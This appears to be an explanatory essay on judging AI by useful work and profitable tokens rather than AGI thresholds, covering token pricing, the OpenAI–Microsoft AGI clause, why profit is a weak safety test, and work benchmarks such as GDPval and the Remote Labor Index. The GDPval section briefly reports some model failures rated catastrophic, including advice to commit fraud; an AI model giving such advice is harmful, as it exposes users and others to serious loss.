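# Judging AI by useful work and profit instead of AGI thresholds, and why profit is a poor test of safety

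## AGI thresholds, tokens and what a safety test must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. DeepMind made it a business goal in 2010 and OpenAI followed in 2015. Much of the debate about the dangers of AI has since depended on how close AGI is, but some people in the industry now think the question hardly matters. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, prefers to ask whether AI does productive work and whether its output sells at a profit. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Huang calling tokens, the small pieces of data that companies count to measure AI use, "profitable units of revenues". An obvious objection is that fraud can be profitable too. The strength of that objection depends on what people wanted AGI thresholds for, what a profitable token is, and what anyone can reasonably expect of a safety test.

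### What AGI thresholds are for

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. There is still no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, points out that this added an economic criterion to a concept previously defined by cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten areas of cognition, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

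Definitions of AGI differ so much that two informed people can disagree about whether the same model is AGI. In September 2026 Huang declared that OpenAI's model Astra had reached it. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, asked the economist Basil Halperin about the well-educated-adult standard, and Halperin answered that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines a typical claim of this kind, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many separate tasks, and concludes that the verdict depends materially on which family of definitions the claimant has in mind.

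An AGI threshold is a level of general ability that, when crossed, is meant to signal progress or to trigger a duty, a right or a precaution. These uses have very different requirements, so how much the threshold's vagueness matters depends on the use.

A threshold can be rough if it only marks progress. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't use a single threshold. They propose testing a system on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. One system might beat the median person on nine faculties but fall below the median on memory, while another might reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Researchers can disagree about where in that range "general" begins without anyone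 losing money.

Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI made it the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but only technology short of AGI, so the companies needed a way to determine when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the attempts. Under a 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information uncovered the next year, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the two companies gave an independent panel of experts the job of verifying any AGI claim. Then in April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. The negotiators presumably chose a dollar figure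 because it is far easier to check than a system's intelligence. The figure settled who would own what, and nobody offered it as a finding about risk.

A threshold that triggers precautions must identify the systems able to do harm, and they must cross it before they do any. General ability is a clumsy guide because the abilities of current models are uneven. *A Definition of AGI* reports proficiency in fields that rest on knowledge but critical deficits in long-term memory. A model can fall well short of any general threshold and still be expert at breaking into computers. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8, it held back a more powerful class of models from general release until it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Its stated reason was the danger of hacking, not AGI. So even someone concerned only with safety has some reason to be impatient with AGI milestones.

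### What a profitable token is

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in English averages about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains that images are also converted into tokens.

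Companies charge one rate for input tokens, which the customer sends, and a higher one for output tokens, which the model generates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the same two prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. The bill is a sum:

charge = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input price) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output price)

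Input that the system has stored from an earlier request is charged separately, at a much lower rate. Suppose a customer sends GPT-6.2 Astra a contract of 7,500 words (about 10,000 tokens) and gets back a summary of 375 words (about 500 tokens). The model also generates 1,500 tokens of reasoning, which don't appear in the answer but which OpenAI bills as output. The input costs 8 cents and the 2,000 output tokens cost another 8, of which 6 pay for the hidden reasoning. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more for a given job if it needs more tokens to finish. OpenAI's price for output from this model also ranges from $20 to $120 per million tokens, depending on how fast the customer wants the work.

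A profitable token is one that sells for more than it costs to produce, so whether a token is profitable depends on which costs are counted. The narrowest measure counts only the serving cost, which is the cost of the computing needed to run the finished model for a customer. In the table below, only the $40 price is real. The $28 serving cost, all the later costs and the volume of 100 trillion output tokens a year are assumptions. The imaginary company sells nothing else.

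| | Per million output tokens | Whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 | $4.0 billion |
| Serving cost (assumed) | $28 | $2.8 billion |
| **Left after serving** | **$12** | **$1.2 billion** |
| Staff, marketing and offices (assumed) | $9 | $0.9 billion |
| **Left after running the business** | **$3** | **$0.3 billion** |
| Research and training of new models (assumed) | $21 | $2.1 billion |
| **Left after everything** | **−$18** | **−$1.8 billion** |

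Each token earns 30% of its price over the cost of serving it, and the company loses $1.8 billion. There is no contradiction in this. If *p* is the price per million tokens, *c* the serving cost, *Q* the number of millions sold and *F* the costs that do not rise with sales, then

profit = *Q* × (*p* − *c*) − *F*

With *F* at $3 billion and a margin of $12, the company breaks even at 250 trillion tokens, two and a half times what it sells. Below that volume, it is true both that the tokens are profitable and that the company is losing money. Real accounts show the same pattern. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's business in the GPT-5 period kept about 30% of its revenue after computing costs, roughly broke even after staff and marketing, and lost money once research was counted. According to figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and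 costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's result for the third quarter of 2026 was a 15% adjusted operating profit, an operating loss of $567 million or a net loss of $23.3 billion, depending on the measure.

None of these measures counts costs that fall on outsiders. Economists call a cost or benefit to someone who is neither buyer nor seller an externality. If the customer uses the tokens to write letters that cheat pensioners out of their savings, the margin is still $12 per million tokens.

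### Capability, usefulness, revenue, profit and safety

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating five properties as one. Capability is what a system can do when tested. Usefulness is whether it does work that somebody needs, in the setting where they need it and to a standard they can rely on. Revenue is what customers pay. Profit is revenue minus a stated set of costs. Safety is a low enough chance of serious harm, to users or anyone else, under the conditions in which the system runs.

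An AI system can easily have one property on this list without having the one next to it. In *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI reports that it tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. Someone who mends a leaking tap with help from a free chatbot has had useful work from it without paying, while a firm may go on paying for software that its staff stopped using months ago. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's sales grew by around 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its operating loss grew to more than $10.9 billion.

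Capability scores and token prices are poor measures of safety. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks or how well its conduct fits human values. They leave those tendencies out of their ten faculties and call for separate tools to measure them, along with trials in the real workflow before anyone relies on the system there. Greater capability can also make a system both more useful and more dangerous, since the skill that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief as much as the bank's engineers. Token prices don't reflect that danger. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 only for approved customers, because of its hacking ability, on the same day and at the same price per token.

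### Clearance tests and triggers

A clearance test is one that people accept as a reason to regard a system as safe enough if it passes, such as the yearly inspection of a car's brakes and lights. A trigger is a measured level that brings extra duties or scrutiny, but it doesn't show whether a system is safe. For example, American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, but the size of a deposit doesn't show whether the depositor is a criminal. Anthropic's decision to hold back its more powerful models worked as a trigger, because a model that reached a certain level of ability needed stronger safeguards. The company would still need some kind of clearance test to judge whether those safeguards were good enough.

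Money can be used to decide which AI companies to scrutinize or to judge whether a system is acceptable. A regulator might look harder at any AI company above a certain revenue, as some AI laws already provide, without assuming that revenue indicates danger or safety. Treating profit as a sign that a system is acceptable is a much stronger step, because profit then serves as a clearance test and has to meet the standards for one.

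A safety test can wrongly pass something dangerous or fail something harmless. With profit as the test, a tool for fraudsters passes if the fraudsters pay well, and a free program that reads X-rays for rural clinics fails because it is funded by grants. The two errors are rarely equally bad. A false failure deprives people of something good, but they can often try again later, whereas the harm from a false pass may be impossible to undo. Judging a test still requires counting its false failures, because a test that failed every system would have no false passes.

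What matters is whether dangerous systems pass less often than harmless ones. Imagine 100 AI systems, of which 10 are dangerous, and suppose that 60% of the harmless ones make a profit, which is 54 systems. If 60% of the dangerous ones do so too, 6 of the 60 profitable systems are dangerous. That is one in ten, exactly the share before anyone looked at the accounts, and the test has told the examiner nothing. If customers shun dangerous products and only 2 of the 10 make money, the share falls to 2 in 56, and profit is some evidence of safety. If danger sells and 9 of the 10 make money, the share rises to 9 in 63, or one in seven, and a profitable system is more suspect than one picked at random. The general rule is Bayes' theorem in the form of odds:

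odds of danger, given profit = odds of danger beforehand × (chance that a dangerous system profits ÷ chance that a harmless one does)

The fact that scams make money shows only that false passes happen. To show that profit is worthless as a test of safety, a critic would have to show that the ratio in the brackets is close to or above one, while a defender of profit would have to show that it is well below one. Even in the favourable case above, two dangerous systems pass, which is tolerable if they give bad restaurant advice but not if they can help someone make a pathogen.

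This arithmetic assumes that all ten dangerous systems are tested, but a profit test covers only systems that somebody sells. It misses models still in training, models that a company keeps for its own research, and models that a hobbyist downloads and runs at home. If four of the ten are never sold, the examiner learns nothing about those four, however well the test works on the other six.

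## What companies and researchers have proposed instead of AGI

Academics and chief executives have both complained about AGI as a yardstick. The academic critics mostly want to replace it with many specific goals, while executives usually prefer one economic result, such as money made or growth in output. Between 2005 and 2025, at least four people or companies proposed economic tests, and OpenAI and Microsoft wrote another into a contract. Huang's remarks about profitable tokens resemble these proposals, although he made his best-known remark when asked about demand for chips.

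### The case against AGI as a yardstick

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that they think the goal sets for researchers. One is an illusion of consensus. People who use the term assume that they are working towards the same thing, when one may mean a machine that learns as a child does and another a machine that replaces office staff. Such a vague goal also makes for bad science, because nobody can say what result would count as failure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to treating the choice of goal as purely technical, because deciding which abilities make a machine "general" means deciding which human activities matter. A definition that includes mathematics but leaves out looking after a sick relative, for example, rests on a value judgement. They recommend setting more specific and more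 varied goals, and letting a wider circle of people choose them.

Kahn reports that some critics think technology companies like the term "AGI" because it is ill-defined, which makes it easy to claim great progress towards it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and at about the same time told a Bloomberg interviewer that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". In 2023 a team at Microsoft published a 154-page paper that presented GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI. Many readers dismissed it as hype, and Altman called the model "still flawed, still limited". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the start of an "AGI era" when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the model trailed Anthropic's Claude in some areas, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again,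 and again he's selling GPUs*.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that no level of ability will set off sudden changes in the world, so a better definition of AGI would not rescue the concept. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was a visible success and which mattered to the war at once. AGI, in their view, would have no such moment. If a company released a system that met somebody's definition, firms would still need years or decades to find uses for it, redesign jobs around it and learn where it fails. Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control. A mediocre model in charge of a power station can do far more damage than a brilliant one with access to nothing.

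The point about slow adoption is more convincing for economic benefits than for harm. An accounting firm has to retrain its staff before a new model makes it more productive, but a thief trying to break into the firm's computers can use the model on the day it is released. People who fear AI that improves itself would also reject the premise, because they expect progress to speed up sharply beyond some point. That point would be a threshold even if nobody could define it. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, their argument also counts against the economic alternatives. Employment and growth are among the last things to change when a new technology arrives, so a test based on them gives very late warning.

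### Jobs, money and growth

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed the oldest of the four economic tests, the "employment test", in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He wanted it to replace Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing's test had turned out to reward evasion, and Kahn gives the example of Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that fooled some people largely by answering them with questions. To pass Nilsson's test, AI must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

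Nilsson's test measures the fraction of jobs that machines can do, so AI could pass it without replacing any workers. The fraction could rise even in a country that banned AI from every workplace. Nilsson argued for a general system that could learn new work as a person does, rather than thousands of separate programs, each written for one occupation.

OpenAI's Charter (2018) has a similar test inside its definition of AGI, which refers to systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". In one respect this is stricter than Nilsson's test, because acceptable work isn't enough. The systems must do better than people, and with a high degree of autonomy. But "most" could mean only a little over half, and the Charter leaves open what the half is a share of. One way to write the calculation is

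share of work = total weight of the jobs AI does better ÷ total weight of all jobs

where the weight of a job could be the number of people who do it or the wages they earn. Take an economy of 100 workers, of whom 60 earn $20,000 a year and 40 earn $100,000. If AI outperforms all of the 60 and none of the 40, it has mastered 60% of the jobs, but those jobs bring in only $1.2 million of the $5.2 million paid in wages, or 23%. By headcount the economy has AGI, and by wages it is nowhere near. Someone raising three children at home counts for nothing in either figure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint about hidden value choices therefore applies to economic definitions as much as to cognitive ones.

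Unlike most of these proposals, the Charter ties its threshold to a precaution. OpenAI feared a late race to AGI that left developers no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It suggested that the promise might typically take effect once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. A precaution should take effect before the system exists, but this one requires somebody to forecast when AI will outperform people at most paid work, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong incentive to doubt the forecast.

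In a 2023 essay for MIT Technology Review, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later started Inflection AI, suggested testing an AI system by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to find out what people want to buy, design a product, choose a manufacturer, negotiate the contract and run the marketing. People would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman called a system that could do all this "artificial capable intelligence", which he saw as a step on the way to AGI. He preferred this test to Turing's because it would show what a machine can do, not only what it can say.

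The instruction doesn't specify whether the $1 million is revenue or profit. A system that spent $1.1 million on stock and advertising to make $1 million in sales would meet a revenue target but lose its entire stake. The test also sets no conditions on how the system makes the money, so a system could pass by selling counterfeit goods.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed judging AI by economic growth. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to claim AGI milestones for themselves, and that the real benchmark was a world economy growing at 10% a year. He also mentioned 5% growth after inflation for developed countries. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 5% it doubles in about 14 years, and at 10% in a little over seven. Nadella had the Industrial Revolution in mind. He argued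 that if AI is as important as its makers believe, the gains should appear in national output and go mainly to the industries that use AI, not to the technology companies that sell it.

No individual system can pass Nadella's test of 10% economic growth. That growth would reflect the combined effect of AI as a whole and everything else that affected the economy in those years, and nobody could say which model was responsible. Nadella also had an interest in a demanding standard, because when he spoke, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology still depended on AGI not having arrived.

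These tests can easily give different results for the same system. Suppose that a charity gives away a model that outperforms people at most paid work. The model would meet the Charter's definition and score well on Nilsson's scale, but it would earn nothing, and economic growth might not rise for years. A program that only chooses which advertisement to show each reader might earn its owner billions but be useless for almost any other job. How closely any of these results tracks useful work is a separate problem. Nobody who proposed these tests presented passing one as evidence that a system was safe.

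### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had to turn such ideas into enforceable terms. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". As Willison describes it, this meant that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to reports from the time that Kahn mentions, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent would decide whether that had happened, so OpenAI's side could end Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had achieved AGI.

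Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, tried to exploit the same weakness in a complaint he filed in San Francisco in February 2024. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. His evidence included the paper in which Microsoft's own researchers had said that GPT-4 could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Musk withdrew the suit that June, before the court had ruled on the question, and later brought another in federal court.

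By then Microsoft and OpenAI had already agreed on a more definite test. Their 2023 agreement, in which Microsoft committed a further $10 billion, set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. The figure came from the unusual structure of OpenAI's for-profit arm, which capped what each investor could earn and passed any profits above the caps to the nonprofit. The earliest investors, including Microsoft, were due about $100 billion under those caps, so the agreement in effect defined AGI as a system that could earn enough to pay them in full.

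Accounts of the clause differ on whether profit alone was enough to satisfy it. *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, The Decoder's summary of The Information's report on the agreement, describes a second requirement, that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work. The advertising program in the earlier example could have passed under the version Willison quotes, but under The Decoder's it would fail however much it earned.

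Microsoft had the most to gain from a high profit threshold, since its rights lasted until OpenAI reached it. OpenAI was a long way off. Kahn reports that the company took in $13 billion in 2025, still used up $8 billion in cash, and did not expect to break even until 2030. Even with a profit of $10 billion a year, it would have needed a decade to earn $100 billion. Because the test required only the ability to earn that much, OpenAI could in principle have used a forecast to claim much earlier that it had passed, but Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute the forecast. OpenAI got Microsoft's $10 billion. The nonprofit was the most likely to lose, because it would have to wait longer to control the technology free of Microsoft's claims. Willison recalls a story that the columnist Matt Levine made up in 2023, in which OpenAI builds a benevolent superintelligence and its board then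 hands the investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". Under the profit test, OpenAI would more or less have had to pay the investors before its technology counted as AGI.

The companies handed the decision to a panel of experts in October 2025, but OpenAI's (2025) announcement didn't include the standard the panel would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process remained the same.

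By this stage, less depended on whether AGI had been declared. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. It would still lose its exclusivity once AGI arrived, including the arrangement that let developers reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Neither company could be trusted to decide alone, because OpenAI would have saved money if AGI was declared early and Microsoft would have benefited from a delay. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, though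 OpenAI described those limits as far above what leading models then needed.

Under the terms of April 2026, what Microsoft and OpenAI owe each other depends on set dates and amounts, and no longer on whether AGI has arrived. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops sharing revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a fixed total.

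No version of the AGI test that the companies published or journalists reported included a safety criterion. A system could have passed by selling a lot of office software, and designing a dangerous virus for anyone who asked, free of charge, would not have brought a model any closer to the threshold. The October 2025 announcement mentions safety once, when it extends Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but it doesn't specify the guardrails. That phrase limits what Microsoft may do with the technology and doesn't affect whether the technology counts as AGI.

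### Huang's statements in 2026

Huang said in 2026 that AGI had arrived and also that it no longer mattered whether it had, two claims that are in some tension. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and suggested a range of five to 20 years. This test resembles Suleyman's on a much larger scale, and few AI researchers would accept it as a definition of AGI. "I think it's now", Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." According to Kahn, he then pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation Huang turned to a harder economic test and put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. (An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal with little human direction.)

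By May, Huang was talking mainly about money. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him telling investors that "Tokens are now profitable", and in a statement Nvidia published, he described AI agents as "doing productive work, generating real value". In that month's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (Nvidia, 2026), he said that "compute is revenues, compute is profit" and that he expected the largest cloud companies to keep spending because they would have no revenue without computing power.

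Huang expanded on this in Taipei in June. He argued that the income of a data centre with one gigawatt of electricity depends on how many tokens it can produce per watt, because "every token is profitable, every token is revenues". That can't be literally true, since AI companies give many tokens away to people who use their chatbots for free. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s GTC Taipei 2026 keynote* (2026) reports that, as evidence that the work was useful, he said the number of code changes developers save on the website GitHub had nearly tripled between 2023 and early 2026, while the number of professional developers had not. He suggested that developers earning $3 trillion between them could now produce $9 trillion of work, and dismissed the idea that AI reduces jobs as "complete nonsense".

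The remark that drew most attention came on 26 August, near the end of Nvidia's quarterly earnings call. According to the transcript, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), it followed a question from the analyst Ben Reitzes. He mentioned self-improving AI and OpenAI's statement that it might reach AGI by the end of the year, and asked how such developments would affect Nvidia and demand across the industry.

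Huang replied that demand would rise further. He said Nvidia had about 40,000 employees and would in future have 400,000 agents, or four million, running day and night. Agents already improved themselves in a crude way, he said, by updating a file of notes after each task on how to do it better. In his view, one could say that AGI had been achieved for many tasks, and such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He thought what mattered most "for the industry" was that AI was doing productive and useful work and generating profitable tokens, and that more computing power would generate more tokens and so more profit.

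Huang was therefore explaining to investors why customers would keep buying chips. Eight analysts asked questions on that call, and none asked about safety. His answer did not suggest that profitable systems are safe, or that governments should stop watching for dangerous abilities. He also did not say which costs a profitable token has to cover. Earlier in the call, he had said that the leading AI labs had "fantastic" margins. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the same call that the labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. Both statements can be true if Huang was counting only the cost of serving the models.

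Nvidia has an obvious interest in this way of measuring AI. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93%, from data centres. By August it had also invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs, which buy its products, and it was helping some of them obtain credit. Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing, but she rejected the description. A milestone such as AGI is also less useful to a chip seller, because customers might question the need for more data centres once someone reached it, whereas there is no limit to how many profitable tokens a company might want. Nvidia's interest doesn't make Huang's claims false, and the labs' sales were growing fast, but it helps explain why a list of what matters most ended with the need for more computing power.

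Huang declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI eleven days after he had called such milestones senseless. He noted that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more due to come online soon. TechSpot compared this with his declaration in March and said that he sounded both times as though he was trying to sell more chips. The criticism has some merit, because Huang treated AGI as meaningless when an analyst suggested that it might change demand, but as an achievement when it reflected well on his products.

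*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced Huang's resignation as president and chief executive five days before its next call with investors, on 17 November. The chair of the board linked the resignation to a disclosure about Huang's personal behaviour and said that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Kress, the interim chief executive, led the call, and the commercial message changed little. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter.

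According to the summary in AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, Nvidia's managers said on the November call that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, which was speeding up the use of AI. The imaginary company from earlier, which charges $40 per million tokens and spends $28 serving them, would charge $16 after a 60% cut and lose $12 on every million unless its serving cost also fell. That cost may well fall, since Nvidia says its newest system, Vera Rubin, produces tokens at a thirty-fifth of the previous system's cost. Competition and better chips can therefore make a model's tokens go from profitable to unprofitable and back within a year, without changing the model or any dangers it has.

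### Schwartz's objection

Technology columnist Eric Hal Schwartz connects Huang's remarks with safety in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. He agrees with much of what Huang said. Schwartz writes that AGI has become nearly useless as a measure of progress because companies can redefine it to suit whatever their latest model does well. He calls it "a promotion, not a scientific standard" and would be glad to see the industry stop organizing its hopes and fears around it.

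Schwartz disagrees with Huang about what follows. Films have taught people to expect the danger to come from a machine that becomes self-aware and starts a war, and he thinks this distracts them from harm that is already happening. Criminals can use today's AI to clone a relative's voice and beg for money, to write messages that trick employees into opening secure systems, and to fill social networks with fake accounts. These tools can do this harm even though no serious definition would count them as AGI. Schwartz suspects that the fixation on AGI may even make regulators' work harder.

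He briefly argues that useful work and profitable tokens are sensible measures for Nvidia, but that for ordinary people who worry about AI, "profitability is not much of a safety test". Scams are profitable, he writes, which is why there are so many of them. A company can also profit, at least for a while, by firing its staff and using a model that is 30% as good at 10% of the price. He would rather have regulators look at who holds power over AI and who bears the losses when it fails.

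Schwartz overstates what Huang proposed. He writes that Huang wanted to replace the concept of AGI, and he quotes the phrases about useful work and profitable tokens but omits the words "for the industry". A chief executive who tells shareholders what drives sales is not making a claim about what makes a product safe.

Airlines answer to safety inspectors who examine the engines instead of relying on financial reports. For AI, many people had been using AGI as a rough marker of when to become seriously worried. Huang dismissed that marker on behalf of the industry, and none of the three things he listed instead would warn anyone of danger. Profit is a tempting substitute because publicly traded companies have to publish it every quarter and readers can compare one company with another. Schwartz's objection is best read as a warning against using profit to judge safety, which it was never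 designed to measure.

The claim is also modest when read this way. Schwartz gives two examples of false passes and doesn't estimate how common they are. He calls profit "not much of" a safety test, which leaves open that it may be a weak one.

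## How well revenue and work tests measure usefulness

Useful work and profitable tokens, which Huang prefers to AGI milestones, are hard to measure. Researchers test usefulness by giving models the kind of work people are paid to do and having people judge the results. The scores depend heavily on which work the researchers choose. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared several such tests in February and found a top score of 74% on one and 4% on another. Investors look instead at what customers pay, which depends on prices and financing as well as on what a model can do.

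### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of America's GDP. In each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that people do most of the work on a computer. To check this, GPT-4o classified each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

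Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files to work from, and the finished product an expert made in response. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a spreadsheet with a quote for a prospective client. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. The first scores came from a subset of 220 that OpenAI has made public.

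To grade a model, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the model's work against the human expert's without being told which is which. The model succeeds if the grader prefers its work or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour. Graders can sometimes tell which work is the model's, because models have recognizable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so every score depends partly on the graders' personal preferences.

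In GDPval's first round, in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying on 47.6% of tasks. The 74% that Brand and Burnham found in February 2026 was GPT-5.2 Pro's score, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. That score predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and GDPval was already becoming less able to distinguish the best models.

Matching an expert on a task doesn't make a model equally useful, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what an employer would pay if an expert reviewed each model's attempt and redid the task whenever it wasn't good enough:

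expected cost = model cost + review cost + (1 − *w*) × cost of an expert doing the task

Here *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough. An expert's work on an average task cost $361, and a review cost $86. GPT-5 did the task for about 76 cents, 1/474 of the expert's cost, but its *w* was only 39%. The expected cost was therefore $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, which is 15% less than using the expert alone. With the older GPT-4o, whose *w* was 12.5%, the expected cost was about $402, more than using the expert alone. Halving the price of GPT-5's tokens would have saved only 38 cents, while raising *w* by ten percentage points would have saved $36.

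The calculation also leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. When other experts re-examined the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 saved $54 a task, so one mistake costing $5,400 in every hundred tasks would cancel the saving.

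### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) mostly from jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They left out work that a standardized test can't handle, such as tutoring, which requires talking to a client, and search-engine optimization, whose results take time to appear. They kept 240 projects from 550 submissions and a smaller number found elsewhere. These projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis.

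Each project contains the client's brief, the files needed for the job and a freelance professional's finished work. On average, a project took the professional 29 hours and cost $633, with a median cost of $200. The AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned job. The index's score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

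In 2025 the judges took 11 minutes on average and agreed 94% of the time. That is very little time to assess 29 hours of work, but many failures were easy to spot. About 36% of the AI submissions were incomplete and 18% contained corrupt or empty files. One agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to disagree more as AI work became more complex, so the short judging time matters more now that scores are much higher.

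The best score has risen quickly. In the table below, the July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the October figure comes from Scale AI's Scale Labs leaderboards. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the November figure, which Anthropic published when it launched Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date | Best system | Projects completed acceptably |
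|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of this rise comes from better working conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and a budget of $30, on computers that lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. The models also improved. Under the July conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and GPT-5.5 had $50.

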